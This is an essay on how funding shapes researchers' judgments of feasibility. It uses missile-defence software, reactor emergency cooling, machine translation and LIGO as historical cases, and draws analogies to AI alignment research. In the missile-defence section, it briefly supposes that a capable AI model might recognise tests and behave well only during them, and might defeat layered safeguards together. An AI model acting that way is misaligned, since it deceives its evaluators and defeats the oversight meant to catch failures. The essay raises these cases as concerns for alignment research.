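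Alignment also differs from the tobacco case because no AI company can privately know whether superintelligence can be aligned, whereas tobacco companies privately accepted the evidence that smoking caused cancer while paying to create doubt about it. Some leaders of AI companies openly warn that their products could be dangerous, but cigarette makers wanted the public to think theirs were safe. Even a funder that isn't hiding evidence can favour research questions that suit its interests. An AI company could pay generously for excellent research on the faults of today's models, and nothing for research on whether it should stop building more capable ones.

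### Measuring bias when nobody knows the answer

Oostrom could measure the effect of sponsorship without knowing how well any drug worked, because different funders had tested the same drugs. Alignment researchers could make a similar comparison on current systems by having a company's team and an outside team test the same safety method on the same model. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a comparison there would have to rely on people's judgments.

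One of the Cochrane measures would still work. Readers who don't know who funded a set of alignment papers could rate how encouraging the results are, and other readers could rate how hopeful the conclusions are. If researchers with one kind of funder regularly drew more hopeful conclusions from equally encouraging results, that would suggest bias, without having to settle how hard alignment is. This comparison would miss any bias in which experiments researchers chose to run.

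Comparing groups with opposite interests can make bias look larger than it is. In drug pairs with at least one unsponsored trial, Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 39%. The effect was 83% when only industry-funded trials were compared, probably because companies on both sides favoured their own drugs. Similarly, a gap between AI company employees and researchers whose donors give out of fear could combine a pull towards optimism with a pull towards pessimism. A neutral group would help separate the two, but few people know alignment well and have no stake in it.

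Missing results would be harder to deal with. Because researchers had registered antidepressant trials in advance, Oostrom could estimate how many had gone unpublished. Alignment research seems to have no comparable register, so when a company publishes three successful tests of a safety method, outsiders can't tell how many others it ran and didn't publish.

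## Historical cases: missile defence and reactor safety, where sponsors needed a solution

When a sponsor controls what its researchers publish, outsiders may learn what the researchers think only if one of them resigns in public or has to answer questions at a hearing. Both happened in American programmes whose sponsors needed a technical problem to be solvable. In the 1980s, the Pentagon hired computer scientists to advise on software for shooting down nuclear missiles. A decade earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission paid engineers to find out whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work.

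We can't tell from two cases how often money distorts judgment, and people remember these two because the researchers' doubts became a scandal. But the people involved explained in letters, reports and testimony what they thought and why they took the money, evidence that a comparison of drug trials can't provide.

### A shield against missiles

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". An official study then found that new technologies held "great promise" for this, despite the uncertainties, according to a Reagan Library summary (2025). The Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to run the programme, which the press called Star Wars. Sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground would spot Soviet missiles as they took off, tell warheads from decoys and destroy them, all within about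 half an hour. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that the office hoped to spend $33 billion over six years.

Computers would have to run the battle, so in the spring of 1985 the office set up a panel on the software and paid its members $1,000 a day. One of them was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada who had advised the US Navy for more than a decade. He attended the first meeting, spent two weeks writing down the problems, and resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* described his resignation as the first known by a scientist the office had hired.

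In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) set out his reasons in eight short essays. He wrote that he had no objection to weapons research in general and that his conclusions were not based on politics.

Parnas started from the premise that software fails differently from most engineered things. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15, because a small change in the load has a small effect. A program that handles 10 missiles and 20 missiles may still crash at 15. It has too many possible states to check, and mathematicians have no simple way to reason from the tested cases to the rest. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using and repairing it. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of army trucks in Vietnam, and programmers flown out to ships by helicopter.

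Nobody could test a whole missile defence system under realistic conditions without a nuclear war, and once a war began there would be no time for repairs. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack.

Parnas reviewed the research that people hoped would help. He thought artificial intelligence, as practised then, produced programs that were even harder to trust than ordinary ones. Mathematical proofs of correctness existed only for programs of well under 500 lines. Even a proof would show only that a program met its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for this battle. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", though he did not claim that the system was certain to fail. He expected twenty more years of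 research to leave him just as unable to build it.

### "But it is good for my laboratory"

In the last essay, on funding, Parnas wrote that he had met people who told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for some good research. He asked whether this was honest, given that the public was paying for a defence against missiles, but did not answer, saying he was no expert on moral questions.

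He was more definite about efficiency. In his experience, the Pentagon officials who chose projects could seldom judge them, so they relied on advice from people they knew. He had seen talented researchers take approaches they considered unwise because their "customers" asked for them. He had also seen customers adopt positions they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in those positions. An idea could survive this way with hardly anyone believing in it, since each side took the other's support as evidence.

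Two years later, in an interview published as *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said that when he pressed colleagues who knew the system Reagan had described wasn't real, they repeatedly told him, "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to say that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. He thought they could say this without embarrassment because everyone around them took it for granted.

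These colleagues expressed support for missile defence for strategic reasons, or at least let their participation imply it, without coming to believe in it. In this they were much like the British professor who didn't believe his own claims about impact. But the evidence comes from one man with a cause, who didn't name the colleagues or say how many there were, and some of his friends may have been trying to avoid an argument.

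The programme's own recruiting supports part of his account. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985), an official, Ionson, told university researchers in March 1985 that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous. Paul Gray, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that officials were using universities as political instruments. If Ionson was right, a physicist who took a grant and kept quiet was helping to persuade Congress that the shield was possible.

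Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out, but he kept them. This is some evidence that the sponsor did not punish dissent, though a well-known consultant with a professorship had less to fear than a junior researcher who depended on one grant.

### The case for the software

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered the critics in a *Statement on SDI* (1985). He wrote that no principle of computer science rules out writing 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. AT&T's telephone switching software had close to 50 million lines, and it worked. He feared that his colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their technical knowledge to help the campaign against the programme.

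This is a good answer to critics who thought the program was simply too long, including one McCarthy quoted, but a weaker answer to Parnas. Telephone engineers could test their software on real calls and fix it when it failed, and callers were not trying to fool it. McCarthy mentioned mathematical methods and simulation for systems too dangerous to debug in the usual way, but only as possibilities nobody had fully explored.

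The Pentagon had appointed the panel, the Eastport Study Group, "to devise" a suitable computing system and recommend research, not to judge whether such a system was possible. The panel met for 17 days. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985), published in December, concluded that the software was within the reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years.

However, the members also told their sponsor things it did not want to hear. They agreed with Parnas that such a large program would contain errors, that only a war could test it at full scale, and that neither artificial intelligence nor proofs would be enough. They rejected the designs contractors had shown them, which treated battle management as less than 5% of the cost and something to add at the end. The panel did not think anyone could build the resulting software.

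Its alternative was to have the weapons depend less on one another. Tight coordination, such as making sure two weapons never fired at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20%. Without tight coordination, engineers could test a few parts and infer how the whole would perform, as they already did with America's own missiles. If missiles hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, and one missile's failure doesn't cause another's, planners can expect about 80% of the force to work.

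This argument is weak because it assumes that the layers fail independently. In an invented example, an enemy launches 5,000 warheads at a defence with three layers, each of which stops 80% of what reaches it. If the layers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the warheads get through, which is 40 on average. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared software flaw disables every layer at once, the average rises to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5,000, or 536. Testing one part at a time may never reveal such a flaw, and an enemy would look for ways to exploit one, such as a decoy that every sensor mistakes for a warhead.

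The panel also had a more modest aim than Reagan. It expected the first deployments to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, rather than to provide a near-perfect defence. By 2000–2010, it thought, the planners might have no reasonable assurance of success. A defence could achieve this without being reliable enough for anyone to trust it to protect a city, so Parnas and the panel could both have been right. This is close to problem choice, because "feasible" had come to describe an easier task than the one the president had set.

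One member's change of position is harder to interpret because the record fits two explanations. In July 1985 Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times that he wasn't convinced the system was either feasible or infeasible. Later that year he argued for its feasibility against Parnas in a public debate at MIT. Seitz had spent part of the summer working on the problem and may have learned that it was easier than he thought. He may also have persuaded himself while helping to write the panel's case, as the student debaters did after 15 minutes.

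*“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) presents a teaching module on that debate for university computing courses. Bowyer simplified the exchange to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." He considered Parnas's technical argument essentially correct and thought Seitz had not refuted it.

Parnas accused every member of the panel of standing to profit if the programme continued. The panel did recommend work that researchers like its members could do, including several large simulation systems and a computer network linking the contractors. But selection could have produced a favourable report even if pay had affected nobody's opinion, because the member most certain that the task was impossible left after one meeting and the rest wrote the conclusions.

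### The boycott

Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept" money from the US missile defence programme. Thomsen reprints the text in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018). The signatories declared that a defence good enough to protect the population was not technically feasible, that a lesser one would speed up the arms race, and that taking part would lend the programme legitimacy. *Physics Today* (1986) reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

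Many who signed the pledge to refuse missile defence funding were acting against their own interests, as The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) pointed out, because they could have spent the money on problems they already cared about. Turning down money is better evidence of sincerity than accepting it. Still, signatories who would never have applied gave up little. The pledge also mixed a claim about engineering with claims about arms control and academic freedom, so a signature doesn't show which of these the signatory believed or knew anything about.

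Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, had refused to sign a similar statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded at MIT, because he thought it dishonest to use his scientific credentials to take a position on research he hadn't studied. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned against pressing colleagues to refuse a sponsor for political reasons. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that Ruina had left out the opposing political pressure that came with the funding.

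Both kinds of pressure probably affected what people said. A physicist whose department colleagues had mostly signed had a social reason to call the shield impossible, and a contractor had a financial reason to call it possible. Neither reason shows who was right about the software.

The boycott could also have made the programme's researchers look more confident. Suppose that, of 100 scientists, 30 think the shield feasible and 70 do not. If 60 of the doubters and 5 of the believers refuse the money, 35 people remain, 25 of them believers. The share of believers among the available researchers has risen from 30% to 71% without anyone changing their mind, and the sponsor could truthfully report that most of its scientists expected to succeed.

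### What the programme's fate proves

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) system. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the programme, disputed this. The Soviet Union then collapsed. The first President Bush cut the plan back in 1991 to a defence against small attacks, and the Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993, after about $30 billion had been spent. Since 2004 the United States has kept a few dozen ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence that would include weapons in space.

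Parnas told reporters in 1985 that nobody would ever build the system, and nobody built the one Reagan described. This is only weak support for his argument, because the programme ended without a decision about the software. The Soviet threat had receded, the programme was expensive, and its lasers were far from ready. Physics Today (1987) reported that, as early as January 1987, few of the programme's supporters or opponents expected it to outlast Reagan in its existing form.

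If the United States had built the shield and no war had come, that wouldn't have settled the matter either, because Parnas claimed that nobody could know whether it worked. One of his supporting points is out of date, since computer scientists have now proved the correctness of programs many times longer than 500 lines. But they still need a specification for such proofs, and that was the more basic of his two objections to proofs.

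Governments may also want a missile defence system even if it is unreliable. Bowyer notes that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary in 2001, argued that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice. If so, showing that a technology is unreliable may not stop its sponsor from deploying it.

### How far missile defence resembles alignment

Alignment most closely resembles missile defence in the difficulty of testing. Developers may have to rely on a method for aligning superintelligence before anyone can try it on a superintelligence, just as the shield would have faced its first full test in a nuclear war. Alignment also has something like the problem of decoys, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Developers who respond by stacking several imperfect safeguards are assuming, as the Eastport panel did, that failures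 will be independent, but a model that understood all the safeguards could make them fail together.

Alignment researchers can practise on weaker AI systems, which people use every day and developers can repair. Missile defence researchers lacked this advantage because there was no small nuclear war to practise on. How much the advantage helps depends on whether lessons from weaker models carry over to much stronger ones, which is a main point of disagreement among alignment researchers.

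An alignment researcher may also reason much as Parnas's friends did, doubting that a technique will ever work on superintelligence but taking the money because the research is interesting or because it improves today's models. The second reason is better than any the friends gave, because a safer chatbot is valuable in itself. It is misleading only if the funder or the public thinks the money is buying safety from superintelligence.

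The comparison fails most seriously on the effect of refusing to work. A scientist who boycotted missile defence withheld labour from the project he wanted to stop. In alignment, the dangerous project is building the AI, and safety researchers are a small part of it. If everyone who thought alignment hopeless refused to work on it, the companies could carry on with fewer people looking for faults. A pessimist can therefore have an honest reason to stay, so staying on the payroll is weaker evidence that a researcher thinks the problem can be solved than it was for missile defence in 1985.

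### A regulator that needed its reactors to be safe

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power. One of its divisions developed new reactors and also controlled most reactor safety research. The people who decided which safety tests to fund were therefore also responsible for the technology's success.

The dispute was about accidents in which a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 7% of its full power, because the used fuel is radioactive. Without cooling water, the fuel can start to melt within minutes unless an emergency system floods the core. In the 1960s utilities began ordering much larger reactors, and engineers could no longer assume that the surrounding building would contain a melted core. Public safety came to depend on the emergency cooling system,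 which nobody had tested in a full-sized reactor.

In late 1970 engineers at the Commission's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor with electric heaters. Most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The result showed that the computer programs used to predict such accidents left something out. Because the model differed from a commercial reactor in important ways, the test didn't show that the real systems would fail.

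On 29 June 1971 the Commission issued interim standards for emergency cooling, effective at once, and that November it opened a formal proceeding on them (court ruling, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The Commission presented the standards as a response to new information, including the Idaho tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the information counted against the Commission's position and that nobody yet knew enough to license the plants.

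### What the laboratory staff said

The hearings ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973. Reactor makers and the Commission's regulatory staff defended the standards. The critics could cross-examine them and question the engineers who had done the research, most of whom worked at Idaho or at Oak Ridge, the Commission's laboratory in Tennessee.

Many of these engineers shared the critics' doubts. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named more than two dozen colleagues with reservations about the standards. Managers from Idaho said the division that funded their work had screened their reports and discouraged them from discussing problems with the regulators. Internal memos showed that two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had argued in 1971 that the evidence was too weak to support licensing. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the Commission's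 chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments.

The members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Commission's senior outside advisers, stayed away from the rule-making hearing. Siess (1972), in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, told the chairman that no member should take part personally, because the committee gave its advice only in written consensus reports. This rule protected members from hostile lawyers, but it also meant that nobody could find out which of them disagreed or how strongly.

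In 1973 the campaigner Ralph Nader sued to shut down plants licensed under the interim standards. In the complaint, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), he accused the Commission of ignoring both this committee and the heads of its own cooling research programme. A complaint gives only one side's case, but the testimony supports what he alleged about the researchers.

Many of these engineers still thought the Commission's standards lacked support after working for it for years, so their beliefs had not followed their funding. Knowing the tests well seems to have kept them cautious, as with the missile engineers in MacKenzie's study. The Commission did influence what outsiders heard, much as drug companies did when they chose not to publish trials. Its public statements were confident, but a confidential survey of its laboratories would have found a good deal of worry.

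The doubters also had interests at stake. The division had been cutting research on ordinary reactors to pay for a new type that would breed its own fuel, so an engineer who called the evidence inadequate was also arguing for his own budget. When Dixy Lee Ray became chairman in 1973, she moved the safety work into a separate division and pushed for much more money, a large part of it for emergency cooling. The critics' lawyers also had reason to question the witnesses who would help them most, so we can't tell from the hearings what the average engineer thought.

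Some dissenters lost their jobs or resigned. Weinberg lost his post at the end of 1973, and later recalled a powerful congressman, Chet Holifield, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg had also fought the Commission over which reactors to develop, so safety was probably not the only reason he lost the post. Carl Hocevar, an Idaho engineer who had worked on the computer models, resigned in September 1974 so that he could criticise the programme openly.

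### The split, and who was right

The Commission announced somewhat stricter permanent standards in December 1973, lowering the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel from about 1,260°C to 1,204°C. Congress abolished the Commission the following October. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, with its own safety research, and a separate energy agency took over reactor development. The cooling dispute had helped discredit the old arrangement, but Congress also wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil crisis.

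The best test of the cooling came afterwards, from 1978, when engineers in Idaho drained a small working reactor and let the emergency system flood it. The fuel stayed cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. In March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The emergency pumps had started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned the pumps down.

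The engineers who testified were right that nobody in 1971 had good enough evidence to be confident in the emergency cooling systems. The systems were nonetheless better than many of them feared, and the worst accident began with a stuck valve and confused operators, not the large pipe break that the hearings had focused on. Ford (2022), in *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?*, argues that regulators kept assuring the public that the risk of a massive accident was "vanishingly small" when they knew they could not prove it. Ford ran the Union of Concerned Scientists and cross-examined witnesses in 1972, so he is hardly neutral. Later tests suggest that the assurances about emergency cooling were roughly true, even though regulators lacked good enough evidence for them at the time.

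The Commission had meanwhile ordered a study to estimate the overall probability of an accident by combining the chances of failure of thousands of components. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety official, privately wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics harshly criticized the result, and in 1979 the new regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The method survived, and a *Book review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history by the regulator's historian, Tom Wellock, credits better measurement of risk with much of the later improvement in safety. A sponsor's need for an answer can lead researchers to publish a number too early, but it can also lead them to invent a useful way of calculating it.

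### How far reactor safety resembles alignment

A frontier lab is in much the same position as the old Commission. It builds the technology, pays many of the people who know most about the dangers, and decides which of their findings to release. The reactor case suggests that alignment researchers inside such a company may be more worried than its public statements indicate, and that those statements are an unreliable guide to the researchers' opinions.

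Outsiders learned what the laboratory engineers thought because the law gave critics a hearing, with documents and cross-examination. Alignment has no equivalent, though some AI companies now admit outside assessors on terms the companies negotiate. However, alignment researchers argue in public far more freely than Oak Ridge engineers did in 1971, so there may be less for a hearing to uncover.

Separating the promotion of reactors from their regulation removed the reactor builders' control over safety research, but safety researchers still had an interest in finding that more research was needed. Alignment researchers would have the same interest whether a company, a government or a worried donor paid them.

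Reactor engineers also had a well-defined accident to study. They knew which pipe might break and what temperature the fuel could stand, so they could eventually build a reactor and break the pipe. Alignment researchers do not agree on what failure in a superintelligent system would look like, let alone on an experiment that would rule it out. Even though the reactor engineers had a clear question, the decisive tests came about seven years after the first standards, when dozens of reactors were already running. Operators could still have shut those reactors down if the results had been bad.

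## Historical cases: machine translation and gravitational waves, where judgments of feasibility were later tested

Nobody built the missile shield that Reagan described, so nobody knows whether its software would have worked. Predictions about machine translation and gravitational-wave detection were eventually tested. Researchers told governments that computers could soon translate Russian and that lasers could detect gravitational waves, and critics said they could not. Computers and lasers now do both routinely. The people with the most money at stake were not always the worst judges of what was feasible.

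### The Georgetown demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute and had arranged the demonstration with IBM, predicted that machines might be translating important kinds of text "five, perhaps three, years hence".

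The program had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules, according to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004). One rule chose between two English words by checking what came next, so the program translated the Russian stem *ugl-* as "angle" or "coal" depending on the word's ending. The developers wrote many of the dictionary entries to suit the 60 or so sentences they had chosen. None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. When the Georgetown researchers later examined the program as a basis for a larger one, they abandoned it within a few months.

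Hutchins thinks Dostert's main aim was probably to attract research money, which came in June 1956. The National Science Foundation (NSF) officially awarded the grant, but the Central Intelligence Agency supplied the funds. By then the Soviet Union had started its own programme, apparently prompted by reports of the demonstration, and American officials didn't want to fall behind. Money probably didn't create Dostert's belief, though, since he had gone to the field's first conference in 1952 as a sceptic and come back an enthusiast, four years before the grant.

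### Bar-Hillel's argument

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher, began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951. He thought he was probably the only person in the world then spending more than half his time on it. He returned to Jerusalem in 1953, toured the American research centres in 1958, and then published a long critique, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He estimated that worldwide spending on machine translation had risen from little more than $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958.

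Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had doubts about machine translation from the start, though he is often remembered as an enthusiast who lost faith. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), written while he worked at MIT, he said that accurate translation without human help was not achievable in the foreseeable future. By 1960 he said that it was not achievable at all. The US Navy's research office sponsored this later critique, so at least one government funder was willing to support work that argued the goal was out of reach.

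Bar-Hillel's main argument, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), rests on the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or rule of grammar supplies that fact. Colleagues suggested giving the machine such knowledge, but Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he considered absurd. People can also infer endless further facts from the ones they know, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

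He also explained how honest researchers could think they had nearly finished. Suppose a program reduces the possible English versions of a Russian sentence from tens of thousands to 81, leaving only four words unsettled, with three possible meanings each. It has ruled out more than 99% of the versions, but the last four words may be the ones that require understanding. He called this the "80% fallacy", because the last fifth of a job can take many times the effort of the rest.

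Bar-Hillel also complained that some groups made their claims hard to check. One Georgetown team said it would soon have fully automatic, high-quality translation of Russian chemistry papers. An outsider could test this only by choosing the texts or reading the whole program, and the team had allowed neither. Linguists in both the United States and the Soviet Union used their funding to do solid basic research "under the auspices, not to say disguise" of machine translation, much as Parnas's colleagues later supported missile defence for the sake of their laboratories.

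### ALPAC and the loss of funding

In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF, which had paid for much of the American research on machine translation, funded the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them on it. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked in the field and become disillusioned. Oettinger (1963) had already endorsed the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

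ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) used better evidence than a demonstration. In one set of tests, people who read unedited machine translations of physics documents were 21% slower and understood 29% less than people who read human translations. The committee concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It also found that the government had more translators available than it needed, which is an argument about the problem's importance rather than its tractability.

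The critics also wanted funding. Pierce asked the NSF to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers, in which some of the committee's members worked. The committee was therefore not simply recommending lower spending, though this doesn't undermine the reading tests.

Hutchins (1996) writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". He adds that people can exaggerate its effect, since Georgetown's project had received nothing after 1963 and a few others continued into the 1970s. Britain similarly cut funding for artificial intelligence after 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill told its Science Research Council that the field had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised.

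### How computers learned to translate

Around 1990, researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and had a program learn from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program estimated which words and phrases usually corresponded. Neural networks replaced this statistical method in the 2010s, and large language models then learned to translate as one skill among many. Nobody had to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, because the models learned facts about boxes and playpens from the text they were trained to predict.

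By 2025 translation systems had improved so much that *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) called for harder tests in the field's main annual competition. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on several years of ratings from that competition, reports that the human translations used as a standard are no longer the best translations.

Dostert was therefore right that machines could translate, but his predicted date was half a century too early, and his method had almost nothing to do with the eventual success. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world and that the programs of his day had no way to get it, but he wrongly claimed that no "imaginable" program could.

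He had named the approach that later worked. In 1951 he wrote that full automation would require either the frequencies of word sequences or a "learning" organ, and in 1960 he said he did not believe that machines unable to learn would ever consistently produce high-quality translations. But he left learning machines out of his survey, and in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called speculation about them premature, which it was, given the computers of the time. He had good grounds for saying that full automation was impossible with anything people then knew how to build, but he weakened that judgment by saying it would never be possible.

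### Weber's bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in another. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them. He had suspended aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne near Washington and Chicago, and they seemed to vibrate at the same moments.

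In 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing the scientists involved, and he followed the field for more than four decades, writing books such as *Gravity's Shadow* (2004). Several groups built their own bar detectors and found nothing. Collins argued that this could not by itself refute Weber, because of a problem he called the experimenter's regress. Scientists can't tell whether a detector works without knowing whether there are waves to detect, and they can't know that without a working detector. Weber could always reply that his critics had built poor copies.

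Other evidence counted against Weber. He reported matching signals from his own bar and another laboratory's before learning that the two sets of data were four hours apart. His signals also implied that the galaxy was losing mass implausibly fast. By 1975 almost nobody else in the field believed him. He maintained his claim until he died in 2000, long after he had lost most of his funding, so money can't explain why he continued, though it may have helped him start.

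### The fight over LIGO

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, uses a different method. It splits a laser beam between two tubes, each 4 km long and set at right angles, and compares the light that returns. A passing wave changes the difference between the arms by

Δ*L* = *h* × *L*

where *L* is the length of an arm and *h* is the strength of the wave. For a strong wave, *h* is about one part in a thousand billion billion, so the difference changes by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or less than a four-hundredth of a proton's width.

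Caltech and MIT asked the NSF for $211 million to build two such detectors, and Congress at first refused to fund construction. In March 1991 Tony Tyson of AT&T Bell Laboratories told a House committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough. Tyson knew the subject well, having built a bar detector that failed to confirm Weber's results. But by then he was an astronomer studying faint galaxies, and he and his colleagues depended on telescopes partly funded by the NSF. *U.S. Astronomers Are Furious At Federal Funding 'Failures'* (Crease) describes astronomers' anger at having to close small telescopes before the agency had approved new ones. Many of them feared that LIGO would make the shortage worse. However, its money was to come through the NSF's physics programme, so cancelling it might not have saved any telescopes.

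The Scientist's *Notebook* reported, under the heading "Loose Lips Sink Budgets", that NSF director Walter Massey had publicly blamed scientists for helping to put the project at risk. Researchers who relied on NSF grants could reasonably have taken this as a warning to keep their doubts to themselves.

Congress approved the first construction money later that year. Mervis, in *Funding Of Two Science Labs Revives Pork Barrel Vs. Peer Review Debate*, reported accusations that politics had influenced the choice, and the detectors did bring jobs to Louisiana and Washington State. The vote was therefore not a scientific judgment. *Good News for NSF's Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that the NSF's governing board approved a revised plan in November 1994, after trouble with the project's management.

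LIGO searched for gravitational waves from 2002 to 2010 and found none. Engineers then installed much more sensitive equipment in the same tubes, as the builders had planned from the start. On 14 September 2015 both detectors recorded a wave from two black holes that had merged more than a billion light years away.

Tyson's criticism of the first version of the instrument therefore had some merit. The supporters were right about the project but too optimistic about the date. Kip Thorne, a LIGO founder, bet the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker, later a prominent critic, that someone would detect gravitational waves before 2000, and lost.

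### What separated sound judgments from unsound ones

An observer could not have decided whom to believe by knowing who stood to gain. Dostert wanted funding and was badly wrong about timing, while LIGO's founders wanted far more money and succeeded. The astronomers who opposed LIGO had budgets to protect, but they were partly right about its sensitivity.

Having a calculable target helped more. Scientists could use relativity to calculate how strong a wave any given collision would produce. In 1972 Rainer Weiss of MIT worked out the main sources of noise that could hide such a wave, from ground tremors to the jitter of the laser. Scientists therefore knew roughly how good a detector had to be. They were mainly unsure how often suitable collisions happened, but they could calculate how much a better detector would help. A detector ten times as sensitive can pick up the same event ten times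 as far away, and so covers a thousand times the volume of space. If, for illustration, the first version could expect one detection every fifty years, the better one could expect twenty a year.

Translation had no such target. Nobody could say how many facts or how much computing power it would take, so predictions that it would take five years or never happen were both guesses. The crucial step in Bar-Hillel's argument was that he couldn't see how a machine would acquire the knowledge, although the argument looked like a proof.

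LIGO's team also had meaningful milestones. To measure the instrument's sensitivity without a gravitational wave, they could move a mirror by a known amount and check whether the instrument detected the movement. In 2010 a few members secretly added a fake signal to the data. The rest found it, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. This partly broke Collins's circle, because it showed that the team could find a real signal if one arrived. The Georgetown demonstration only resembled a milestone, since its developers had chosen the sentences. ALPAC's reading tests were much more informative because they used documents that people wanted to read.

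Criticism from people competing for the same budget is harder to judge, because they have a reason to exaggerate but also often know exactly where a project is weak. One solution is to look for a sceptic without a competing project. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped to discredit Weber's claims, was wary of LIGO and pressed the NSF for a serious independent study. He joined the panel that carried out the study in 1986, and it endorsed the project. In 1991 that endorsement should have counted for more than Caltech's confidence or the astronomers' alarm.

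### The bias in choosing cases

Both problems turned out to be solvable, so it would be unfair to judge critics in general by these two cases. A success can refute the claim that something is impossible, but years of failure can't confirm it. Suppose experts call 100 projects impossible and 10 of them succeed within fifty years. The other 90 remain unfinished, and nobody can prove that they will never work. A historian who collects only settled cases will find that the experts were wrong all 10 times, although they may have been right about the other 90.

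The verdict also depends on when someone writes the history. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (1996), Sergei Nirenburg, who worked on translation systems that use stored knowledge, wrote that Bar-Hillel was famous because his forecasts were correct. Nirenburg expected the new statistical methods to run into limits too, because language is open-ended. A history of LIGO written in 2010 would have described a very expensive instrument that had detected nothing, as its critics had warned. Xenotransplantation looked like a failure in 2003 but now looks more like a field that is progressing slowly.

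If a project loses its funding, its promise may never be tested. In October 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, according to AIP's history of LIGO's funding. Physicists never found out what it would have discovered. After the 2015 detection, Inside Science called LIGO "a classic example" of what society gains by funding a risky project and sticking with it. But LIGO is a famous example because it worked, and we can't infer much from one success about how often such persistence succeeds.

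These two cases therefore show that someone with a financial interest can judge feasibility correctly, and that a well-argued claim that something will never work can be wrong. They don't show how often either happens, and the success of machine translation is no reason to expect that alignment will prove solvable.

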